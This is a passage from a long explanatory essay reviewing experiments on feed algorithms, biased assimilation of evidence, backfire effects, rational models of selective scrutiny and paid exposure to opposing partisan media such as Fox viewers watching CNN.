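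The researchers who ran the chronological test acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues accept this caveat but consider it insufficient, because the feed used for comparison changed partway through. Their objection is right about misinformation but weaker for the experiment on like-minded sources, in which both groups had an algorithmic feed with the same emergency changes and the control group's share of like-minded content stayed steady. Still, because everyone's feed was calmer, there may have been less harm for the experiment to undo. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes how the company later made news less prominent in the feed.

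Three months may also be too short to undo the effects of years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by turning an algorithm on for some users and off for others. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one.

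As on Facebook, switching the algorithm off did not change people's political attitudes, but switching it on moved their views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was switched off, so it still affected what they saw in their chronological feeds.

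A null result from turning off an algorithm therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm never had an effect. But on X, the average user moved to the right, and turning the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation. A filter bubble in Pariser's sense would have pulled liberals and conservatives in opposite directions.

Another limitation of all these experiments is that they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage for all its users, politicians and journalists might write different posts, and no experiment on scattered volunteers could detect that. A change to everyone's feed could have a much larger effect than these studies found, or a different one.

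### Seeing the worst of the other side

Contrary to the echo chamber theory, people online may see plenty of the other side, but mostly its angriest members, and dislike it more as a result. If so, mixing people's feeds could make polarisation worse. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* cites a field experiment on American Twitter in which political polarisation increased after people saw posts by opinion leaders from the opposing party.

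Platforms have a reason to show such posts because hostile and moralising content attracts clicks and replies. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users rated how individual tweets made them feel about each political group. Tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm made them feel better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets shown in chronological order did. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Bluesky, a rival to X, in the eight weeks around the 2024 election. A redesigned feed with more varied content reduced users' exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable.

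Those ratings measure a reaction to one post, which may fade within minutes. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) looked for a more lasting effect. During the 2024 campaign, they used a browser extension to change the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, without X's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts reduced affective polarisation by about 2 degrees, and seeing more increased it by about the same amount. Affective polarisation here is the gap between people's ratings of their warmth towards each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees.

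Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. Some kept their ordinary feeds, and the rest got one of five new ones:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
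- One added posts that broke political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- One replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

Together, the five feeds narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. This gap has been widening by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the feeds reversed roughly two and a half years of the trend. On the study's full index of affective polarisation, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. All five estimates had the same direction, but only the feed that also moved hostile posts down (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044) had significant effects on their own.

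The first of these results fits the idea that hostile posts do the damage. The feed that only promoted constructive posts had no significant effect, although Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish it from the version that also demoted outrage. The news feed's success fits less well, because that feed removed no hostility and only added reliable reporting from a range of outlets. The 2020 chronological feed also fits poorly, because it cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half without measurably reducing polarisation. However, it also contained more political and untrustworthy content, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

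These results conflict less with the Facebook experiments than the headlines suggest. Leaving Facebook or Instagram reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, as did using the redesigned feeds. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which subscribing to news outlets from the other side had an effect of the same size. Such an effect counts as null in one study and as a success in another mainly because the studies differ in precision and in how the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Nyhan and colleagues probably would have detected an effect of that size on affective polarisation, so reducing like-minded content may do even less than the other changes.

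An effect of 0.03 is small for any one person. But the new feeds ran only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and a platform could apply such a change to everyone indefinitely. The 0.03 figure might be a slight overestimate. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, Stray and colleagues counted only those who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The final survey had 3,739 responses, though they found no sign that the people who left differed from those who stayed.

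The redesigned feeds did not improve accuracy. Even the one that added credible news had no significant effect on what people knew about current events. That feed and the one that challenged stereotypes also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that people may find bad news upsetting and dislike having their preconceptions contradicted.

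## The death penalty experiments: unequal scrutiny and the instruction to consider the opposite

The feed experiments changed what people saw, but people also decide how much of it to believe. Biased assimilation is the tendency to judge evidence as sounder when it supports one's view. In the best-known experiment on it, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder.

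Lord and his co-authors surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views on capital punishment, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each participant read two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding the reverse. One study followed murder rates over time, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers swapped the methods between participants, so that each method came with a welcome result for some people and an unwelcome one for others. A general preference for one method therefore could not explain why people preferred the study that agreed with them.

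Guess and Coppock (2020) later adapted these materials for *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* In one of their versions, two fictitious researchers compared ten pairs of neighbouring states, and in eight pairs the state with capital punishment had the higher murder rate. Critics objected that ten other pairs might have shown the opposite. The researchers replied with a second set of ten pairs, in which the state with capital punishment had the higher rate in seven.

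The Stanford students first read a card that gave only a study's result, and reported how far it had changed their views. They then read a second card describing the study's method and criticisms of it, rated the study, wrote an essay explaining their ratings, and again reported how far their views had changed. They repeated this with the other study. The table gives averages on scales from −8 to 8, where a positive shift is towards support for capital punishment.

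| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found the reverse | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported shift after the deterrence result alone | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Reported shift after the reverse result alone | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Reported shift after the details of the deterrence study | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Reported shift after the details of the other study | 0.7 | −0.8 |

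Each group thought the study that agreed with it was better, although the opponents weren't impressed by either. When participants had seen only a study's result, both groups said their views had moved in the direction of that result. After they read the details and criticisms, each group said it had moved towards its own side, whichever study it had just read. Over both studies, the same mixed evidence apparently drove the groups further apart, with supporters reporting that they had become 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment and opponents 1.7 points less favourable.

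### Did their opinions really move apart?

Lord and his co-authors asked people how much their views had changed, which is hard to judge about oneself. A supporter who has just written an essay attacking a study that found evidence against the death penalty may feel more convinced, yet answer the same as before when asked whether murderers should be executed.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) later ran four studies and again found substantial biased assimilation. People's reports of how their views on capital punishment had changed also showed polarisation. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's attitudes before and after the evidence has found those attitudes moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. They distinguished people who move from a moderate view to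 an extreme one from people who move from neutral to moderate. The second group has only formed an opinion, and thinking about the subject may be enough to cause that.

When attitudes are measured twice, people picked for their strong views tend to score a little closer to the middle the second time, because some scored unusually high or low by chance the first time. This could hide real polarisation. It could also explain the result of *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its antithesis* (2010), in which 187 students read information for or against the death penalty. Opponents became less opposed, while supporters did not change significantly. The remedy is a control group that answers the same questions without reading the evidence.

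The 1979 experiment had no such group. Guess and Coppock ran it again online in 2014 and randomly varied how much evidence on each side people received. The condition that matched the original, with 118 people, replicated its finding. Their ratings were almost the same as the Stanford students', and they reported moving even further apart. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards capital punishment, and opponents 3.1 points away from it. But when Guess and Coppock compared the randomly assigned groups, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they had received, even when change was measured by people's own reports. Presumably supporters tend to say they have become more supportive whatever they read, and comparing the groups cancels out that habit.

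Guess and Coppock also tested responses to evidence about gun control, on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, in June 2016. On their measure of belief, the control group averaged 0.69, those who saw evidence for gun control 0.72, and those who saw evidence against it 0.62. Only the drop to 0.62 is clearly larger than chance would produce, and attitudes to gun control hardly changed. Neither supporters nor opponents showed backfire, in which people become more convinced of a view after seeing evidence or arguments against it.

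Some people can backfire, moving away from the evidence, even when the average moves towards it. If 80 people move one point towards the evidence and 20 move one point away, the average still moves 0.6 points towards it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this, so they looked separately at the groups in which theories predict backfire. They also checked whether evidence made the answers more spread out, as it should if some people moved away from it. It did not, though they regard that as only partial evidence against backfire.

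### Calm arguments and hostile ones

These experiments may have been too dull to make anyone defensive. Taber and Lodge had raised the same objection in 2006 to earlier studies that failed to find polarisation. They showed students at Stony Brook University impassioned arguments by real interest groups, for and against affirmative action and gun control, and many students' attitudes became stronger. In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that correcting a false claim about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq made some conservatives believe the claim more.

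Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and did not reproduce the second finding, the backfire effect. Defenders of the effect could still reply that a participant may not care about an issue just because it is in the news.

Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, answered that reply by asking participants which issue mattered most to them. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments about that issue and questions to measure each person's attitude to it. Velez and Liu also encouraged participants to reason as partisans, to make backfire as likely as possible. The table shows the results of their five experiments.

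| Experiment | What participants read | Strength of attitude | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, neutral arguments on both sides | No clear change | No clear change |
| 2 | Short, neutral arguments on both sides | No clear change | Fell |
| 3 | A paragraph against their view | Fell | No clear change |
| 4 | A harsh attack on their view | Rose | Rose |
| 5 | A calmer argument against their view | No clear change | Fell |
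| 5 | A harsh attack on their view | Rose | No clear change |

Calm arguments never hardened participants' positions on average, even on the issue they cared about most. Harsh attacks did in both experiments that used them. By then Velez and Liu had switched to new scales, because the old ones couldn't register hardening in someone who already gave the most extreme answer. The new scales might have explained why experiment 4 found hardening and experiment 3 didn't, but experiment 5 used the same new scales and found hardening only after the harsh version. That hardening appeared on only one of the two measures, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that calm arguments don't harden positions.

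An insult gives readers no new reason to think the opposing view is right, so they may be reacting to the attack rather than the argument. The feed experiments also suggested that hostile posts increase dislike of the other party. Anyone looking for the strongest case against their own view would do better to read the opposing side's calmest advocates.

### Why harsh judgements need not lead to backfire

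Backfire is rare, but experiments repeatedly find biased assimilation. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 American participants. Each experiment varied whether a piece of information suited participants' politics and kept everything else as similar as possible. In one by Cohen, Democrats and Republicans both preferred the same welfare policy when they thought their own party supported it.

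The average correlation between how welcome the information was and how favourably people judged it was 0.245. The usual conversion for two groups of equal size is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

which gives a d of about 0.5. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference small enough to be chance. Each side believes otherwise. In a survey of 951 people that Ditto and colleagues also report, Democrats and Republicans each thought the other party's supporters were more biased.

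Training and intelligence don't seem to offer much protection against confirmation bias. In *Publication Prejudices*, 75 journal reviewers judged manuscripts that described identical procedures but different results, and they were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical perspective. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on people's tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of their own opinions, and found that the strength of this tendency had very little to do with intelligence.

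People reliably mark down unwelcome evidence but shift their views towards it anyway, since someone can think poorly of a study and still learn something from it. These are different measurements, and Ditto and colleagues deliberately included only experiments that asked people to judge the information itself, leaving out those that measured only their general attitudes afterwards.

A perfectly rational reader would do both. Suppose a supporter of capital punishment thinks there is an 80% chance that it has a deterrent effect. She also thinks any study is equally likely to be sound, in which case its finding is correct, or worthless, in which case its finding is correct half the time. The chance that a study finds no deterrence is then 75% if there is none and 25% if there is some, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for deterrence.

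- If the study finds deterrence, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 62%.
- If the study finds no deterrence, the probability that it is sound falls to 29%, because she thought that result unlikely to be true. Her belief in deterrence nevertheless drops from 80% to 57%.

She has judged the unwelcome study less than half as likely to be sound as the welcome one, and has still changed her mind considerably. If she reads one study of each kind, the two ratios cancel and she stays at 80%. An opponent who starts at 20% also ends there.

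She would be making a mistake if she threw out the unwelcome study because of her low opinion of it. The ratio of 1/3 already allows for the chance that the study is worthless, so she would be counting her doubts twice. After one study of each kind she would be at 92%, and an opponent who made the same mistake would be at 8%. The same evidence would have moved them further apart, though neither would have backfired, because neither moved against the finding of any single study.

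Quality ratings alone therefore can't establish that people are irrational. Ditto and colleagues admit that explanations based on people's prior expectations are notoriously hard to rule out. But even a reasonable difference in ratings can prolong a dispute. Edwards and Smith (1996), who started from the 1979 experiment, warned that opposing parties may never converge if they disagree about how strong the evidence is.

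### Is it reasonable to look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence?

Lord, Ross and Lepper thought it reasonable for people to give more credit to studies that fit a well-founded expectation. If the participants were at fault, the researchers thought, it was for being too sure of their view to begin with.

Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), thinks this is too generous, because the order in which someone sees evidence shouldn't determine what they end up believing. Suppose two equally reliable experts contradict each other. If a person believes the first one they meet and then discounts the second for disagreeing, their final view depends on which expert they met first. This is a sound objection to permanently discounting a study, but it doesn't apply to the supporter in the calculation above. She ends at 80% in either order because she also revises her opinion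 of the first study when she reads the second.

Kelly defends a different practice, which he thinks is closer to what people do. They spend more time on unwelcome evidence rather than ignoring it, and often find real faults. He imagines Socrates trying to persuade his friend Cebes that the soul is immortal. If Cebes rejects the argument merely because he disbelieves its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. But suppose his disbelief makes him examine the argument unusually closely, and he discovers that a word changes its meaning halfway through. He then has a good reason to reject the argument, because the flaw is just as real as if a believer in immortality had found it.

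The same goes for alternative explanations. A supporter who is told that a state with capital punishment has fewer murders than its neighbour may accept deterrence as the explanation and stop there. An opponent is more likely to look for another, such as a difference in wealth between the two states. If that explanation is plausible, the opponent is right to treat the figures as weaker evidence for deterrence. The two people then have different evidence in a broad sense, because only the opponent has thought of the other explanation. Kelly points out that scientists also work harder on results that contradict an accepted theory than on those it already explains, and few people would call this unreasonable.

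He nevertheless concedes that the practice leaves people with a biased sample. People may reasonably believe what their evidence supports if they are unaware of this bias, but once they know about it, they should be less confident in their initial views.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that even people who know they are scrutinising selectively can rationally drift towards their own side. He compares looking for a flaw with trying to complete a word that has missing letters. People who find a word know there is one, but those who don't are left unsure whether there is none or they missed it, and Dorst calls such evidence ambiguous.

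In one of his examples, a reader who is 25% confident that guns increase safety examines a study that supports this. The study has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the reader finds half of all flaws.

| What happens | Probability | Confidence afterwards (Dorst) | Confidence afterwards (standard Bayesian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader finds a flaw | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| There is a flaw but the reader misses it | 25% | 23% | 27% |
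| There is no flaw | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| Average | | 24.2% | 25% |

The last column follows the rule from the chatbot experiment, under which people can't expect evidence to move their belief in a particular direction. A standard Bayesian who finds no flaw can't tell whether they missed one or there was none, so they respond the same way in both cases, and the average stays at 25%. In Dorst's model, a reader who missed a real flaw can remain more suspicious than one who searched a sound study, although neither can be certain they responded correctly. Each search then lowers expected confidence by less than a point, but the effect adds up over many studies. In his simulations, two groups that start at 50% end up far apart in their beliefs, even though everyone always examines the study they expect to teach them most.

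The dispute is therefore about whether it can be rational to respond differently to two situations that one can't reliably tell apart. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard rule. The answer matters less for someone deciding how to handle evidence in future, because Dorst accepts that anyone choosing a lifelong policy should expect equal scrutiny to make them more accurate.

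Unequal scrutiny can mislead a reader even when every criticism is correct and each search is a sensible use of time. Suppose there are ten studies on each side of a question, and five of each ten have a serious flaw. A reader checks the unwelcome studies carefully and finds four of their five flaws, but skims the welcome ones and finds only one. That leaves nine welcome studies and six unwelcome ones. If each remaining study has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of its side, a reader who began at even odds ends up at 8 to 1, or 89%, in favor of the welcome conclusion. The reader should still be at 50%, because each side has five sound studies.

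This is also a danger for the three-step method. Someone who finds the strongest case against their view and then looks for the best reply will probably put more effort into the reply. They need to examine their own case as severely as the opposing one.

### Asking what one would think of the opposite result

In *Considering the opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a way to get people to scrutinize evidence for and against their views more equally. They suspected that people don't notice their double standard. If so, asking them to be fair would not help much, but having them imagine the evidence pointing the other way might help more.

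Lord, Lepper and Preston ran two experiments with 150 people in total. The first again used supporters and opponents of capital punishment and the two conflicting studies. The experimenters told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The instruction to be unbiased did little to reduce biased assimilation, while the question about the opposite result removed much of it.

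The second experiment concerned the one-sided questions people tend to ask about someone's personality, such as "How would you liven up a party?" for a possible extrovert. Again, getting people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than telling them to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston did this with an explicit instruction and also with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, which suggests that people can judge more evenly without being asked to when the alternative is in front of them.

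The failure of the fairness instruction makes it less likely that the instruction to consider the opposite worked merely because participants wanted to please the experimenters. If it had, a direct request to be unbiased should have worked at least as well. The failure also fits the accounts of Kelly and Dorst. People who find real flaws in an unwelcome study have no reason to think they are being unfair, so they can obey the fairness instruction without changing anything. When asked to consider the opposite result, they have to go back to the welcome study and look for the flaws they would have wanted to find. Dorst cites several later experiments with the same pattern.

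The technique also works on judgements that have little to do with politics. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that it reduced anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In a real-world setting, experts who listed reasons why the number might be wrong were less affected by it. Listing such reasons differs from imagining a reversed result, although both are called "consider the opposite". Axt and To list two suggested explanations for the technique's effect, that it makes people less certain and that it makes them rely less on whichever outcome is easiest to imagine. They propose that parole board members state reasons for the opposite decision before they vote.

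The 1984 experiments measured whether people judged two sides more evenly, not whether they judged them more accurately. The death penalty studies were invented, so there was no right answer to compare with. More even judgements are not always more accurate. The rational supporter in the calculation above gave the welcome study a 62% chance of being sound and the unwelcome one 29%, and she would have been less accurate if she had made those figures equal. The question about the opposite result is safest when applied to specific criticisms. For example, a reader who dismisses an unwelcome study for comparing only ten pairs of states can check whether the welcome one compared any more.

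## Fox News viewers paid to watch CNN

People in the death penalty experiments read a few pages. Someone who switches to the other side's news gets its version of events for hours every week, which could teach them more or annoy them more. To find out which, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch CNN, which was far more critical of President Trump. They ran the experiment in September 2020, two months before the presidential election, and published it in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

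The researchers told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN, and invited them by letter to take paid surveys. After participants chose up to seven prime-time hours when they would be willing to watch CNN, the researchers divided them at random. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they paid 304 people $15 an hour to watch CNN and left the other 459 to their usual habits. Both groups had been willing to watch CNN, so greater openness among the paid viewers can't explain the results.

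Participants had been watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, according to Lempinen's *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (2022). The media critic Ariana Pekary says in CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) that 92% of them called themselves Republicans.

To check that the paid viewers were watching, Broockman and Kalla sent them five surveys at random intervals, with questions about the CNN programmes they had signed up for. Viewers had to answer correctly to be paid, and on average they got 12.4 of 15 questions right. They watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or about 23 hours over the four weeks, which at $15 an hour comes to roughly $350 each.

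### What changed, and for how long

Three days after the payments stopped, the paid viewers differed from the others on many questions about current events. CJR quotes some of the differences in percentage points:

- They were 13 points less likely to agree that many more police would be shot by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden were elected.
- They were 11 points less likely to think it more important for the president to contain violent protesters than the coronavirus.
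- They were 10 points less likely to believe that Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot.

They were also more supportive of postal voting and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots.

The viewers apparently learned some unwelcome things about their own side, but their political loyalties changed little. Trump's rating on a feeling thermometer fell by 3 points, and trust in him also fell, but trust in Biden did not rise. Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how people voted, which party they identified with, or their attitudes to race, climate change and policing.

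People who are paid to watch CNN might give the answers they think the researchers want. If so, they would probably have praised CNN, but their opinion of CNN did not change. Their opinion of Fox changed instead, and they were 0.20 standard deviations more inclined to disagree that "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it."

Two months later, most of the paid viewers had stopped watching CNN, and their opinions had almost returned to what they were before. Broockman and Kalla think that a favourite network keeps renewing its viewers' beliefs. The viewers may also have forgotten what they saw. Too few people kept watching CNN for the experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

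Some of the new beliefs were more accurate, such as the belief that Democrats were not stealing the election with fraudulent ballots. But the paid viewers also learned less of the information that favoured conservatives in stories that Fox covered heavily, so new gaps in their knowledge partly replaced the old ones.

### What a network leaves out

Broockman and Kalla attribute these gaps to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a network reports or ignores information depending on whether it helps the network's side. During the experiment, Fox concentrated on race and protests, while CNN concentrated on the pandemic and the election. Lempinen quotes Broockman as saying that Fox told viewers essentially nothing about infection rates being much higher in the United States than in other countries. CNN neglected the Abraham Accords, in which Israel established normal relations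 with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, while Fox covered them about fifteen times as much.

When Kalla mentioned this on CNN, the presenter accused him of "both-sides-ism". The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction quotes Broockman and Kalla as writing that they did not assume either network was more objective. They chose Fox viewers because Trump was president and they expected Fox to hide his mistakes. Under a Democratic president, they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox. They didn't test that, so their results can't show whether CNN viewers would have learned as much from Fox.

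Viewers can sometimes catch a false report by comparing it with what they already know. An omission gives them nothing to compare. Suppose a viewer thinks there is an even chance that the president made a serious mistake this month, and expects their network to report such a mistake 90% of the time. The network reports none. The probability of a mistake should then fall to

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 9%

If the network really reports only 20% of its own side's mistakes, the correct figure is 0.8 / (0.8 + 1) = 44%. The viewer has reasoned correctly from a wrong belief about the network. Watching more of the network won't correct that belief, because a month with an unreported mistake looks the same to the viewer as a month with no mistake.

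*Beyond partisan filters*, a paper on news that one side underreports, cites a 2020 poll in which 67% of Americans thought their preferred sources slanted the facts. But suspecting a source doesn't tell people which stories it left out, and many of Enke's participants ignored missing numbers even when they knew exactly how the computer had chosen which ones to leave out. A hostile source can supply the missing stories, for the same reason that the campaigner was the better adviser about drinks when both advisers withheld facts.

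The change in what viewers expected of Fox may therefore have been the experiment's most useful effect. Someone who knows that a network won't report a mistake can stop taking a lack of coverage as a sign that nothing went wrong. But they still have to look elsewhere to find out, and most of these viewers did not.

### When opposing messages pushed people away

An earlier experiment on Twitter had a much less encouraging result. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. Each day it reposted 24 messages from the other side's politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and campaign groups. In weekly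 surveys, the researchers asked about the messages and about an animal picture that the account posted twice a day and deleted before each survey.

Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Bail and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every question about the messages correctly.

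That larger figure is not independent evidence that people who read more tweets moved further. To estimate an effect among people who complied, researchers divide the average effect on everyone who received the offer by the share who complied, assuming that the offer had no effect on the rest. Of 316 Republicans who received the offer, 121 answered some but not all of the questions. Dividing 0.12 by 121/316 gives 0.31, the effect Bail and colleagues report for that group. A stricter definition of compliance lowers the share who complied, which necessarily raises the estimate.

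Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, recruited 37,494 American Facebook users and randomly assigned them to three groups. Levy offered one group subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as *The New York Times*, offered another up to four conservative outlets, such as *The Wall Street Journal*, and made no offer to the third. About half of the users who received an offer subscribed to at least one outlet, even though Levy didn't pay them to.

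After about two months, affective polarisation was 0.03 standard deviations lower among people offered opposing outlets than among those offered outlets from their own side. For people who subscribed, the estimate was 0.06. The offer narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties on the feeling thermometer by 0.58 degrees. Political opinions did not change measurably. Levy also found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to than from those on their own side. This gives some support to Pariser's filter bubble, although the later chronological feed hardly changed the balance of sources.

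The difference between news reports and partisan posts may explain why only Bail and colleagues saw people move away from the views they were shown. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* also notes that Levy used news outlets. This explanation would fit Velez and Liu's finding that harsh attacks, but not calm arguments, harden attitudes. But Bail and colleagues could not identify what caused the reaction. They suggest that Republicans might have resented hearing from political elites, or that more political content of any kind might have had the same effect.

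A slanted source is not enough to cause backfire. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) chose material that should provoke it. Over 12 days, they gave liberals incentives to read six political articles on far-right sites such as Breitbart, and conservatives incentives to read six on strongly left-wing sites such as *Mother Jones*. Participants had to submit each article's address and write a reaction to the article. Browsing records showed they spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each one.

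Participants' views on the economy, climate change, guns, immigration and Trump did not become more extreme. They became slightly more hostile towards people who disagreed with them on a few of these issues, but those effects disappeared after correction for the number of tests. They rated the sites as fairly moderate. They also chose which articles to read, so they could avoid the most irritating ones, whereas Bail's participants saw whatever the automated account reposted.

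Trust in the messenger may also matter. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, studied 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 campaign. They encouraged some participants to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for about five months, and paid them up to $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political videos. These participants' policy views moved left by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with those of people who followed non-political creators.

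Creators who seldom discussed politics had about as much effect on policy views as those who usually did, despite making far fewer political videos. Followers rated the less political creators as more informative and trustworthy. Many participants already leaned left, so the study was not purely a test of opposing content. However, Chmel and colleagues found signs of larger effects among people who disagreed with the creators.

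### How much exposure, and for how long?

The six articles in the Casas experiment take about 16 minutes to read, compared with 23 hours of CNN. Andrew Guess, who also reran the death penalty experiment, and three colleagues tried another light intervention in *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021). During the 2018 midterm elections, they asked a third of their participants to make Fox News their browser's home page and another third to use *HuffPost*, a left-leaning site. The sample was 1,551 people, according to Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021). The Fox group read nearly four more pages a day on the Fox News site, which took about two minutes, and the *HuffPost* group read one more page a day on *HuffPost*, which took about 50 seconds.

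Both groups became better at telling real recent events from invented ones, but their opinions did not measurably change. Their trust in the media fell and was still lower almost a year later. Guess and his colleagues assigned the sites without regard to people's politics, so many participants received a site they agreed with. The loss of trust may come from reading more partisan news rather than from reading the other side. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports that trust rose in an experiment that gave people incentives to follow news organisations, which suggests that the choice of outlet matters.

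The longest experiment took place in Türkiye, where elections are competitive but the government controls much of the media. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, recruited 4,720 people and assigned most of them to an outlet from the opposing side or to a control group. For seven months, participants followed the outlet on social media, received its headlines weekly through an app, and could earn rewards in monthly quizzes.

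People moved towards the side they were reading. Government supporters who received anti-government outlets became 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for the ruling party, but no more likely to support the opposition. Opponents who received pro-government outlets became 5 points more likely to say they would vote for the ruling party. Only the effects of the pro-government outlets on attitudes to the parties lasted another year. Bowles and colleagues attribute these outlets' influence to their broader and more varied coverage, which participants found informative and entertaining.

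Some effects in the Türkiye study reversed over time. After four months, people assigned to pro-government outlets felt somewhat worse about the ruling party, but by the end they felt better about it. A study that ended at four months would have reported a backfire. Bail and colleagues stopped after one month, so nobody knows whether their Republicans would have moved back. Improvements may not last either. Affective polarisation in Türkiye was lower after four months but not after seven, and Levy's last survey came after two months, too early to show whether its effects persisted that long.

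Participants in Türkiye also came to trust the opposing outlets more, unlike the Fox viewers, whose opinion of CNN stayed the same. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, argue that Americans rarely see the other side's outlets and judge them by inaccurate stereotypes, so exposure can improve their opinion of those outlets. But in *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022), a week of opposing news made Democrats less convinced that Fox was unfair but did not change Republicans' view of MSNBC, a liberal channel.

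The main results vary with what the researchers measured as well as with how much people read.

| Experiment | What people received | Political opinions | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla | About 23 hours of CNN in four weeks | Shifted on topics CNN covered, then faded | No clear change |
| Bail and colleagues | 24 partisan posts a day for a month | Republicans more conservative, Democrats no clear change | Not the outcome studied |
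| Levy | Up to four news outlets in the Facebook feed | No clear change | Fell by 0.03 standard deviations |
| Guess and his colleagues | A partisan home page | No clear change | No clear change |
| Casas and colleagues | Six articles from extreme sites | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bowles and colleagues | An opposing outlet for seven months | Moved towards that outlet's side | Fell at four months, not at seven |

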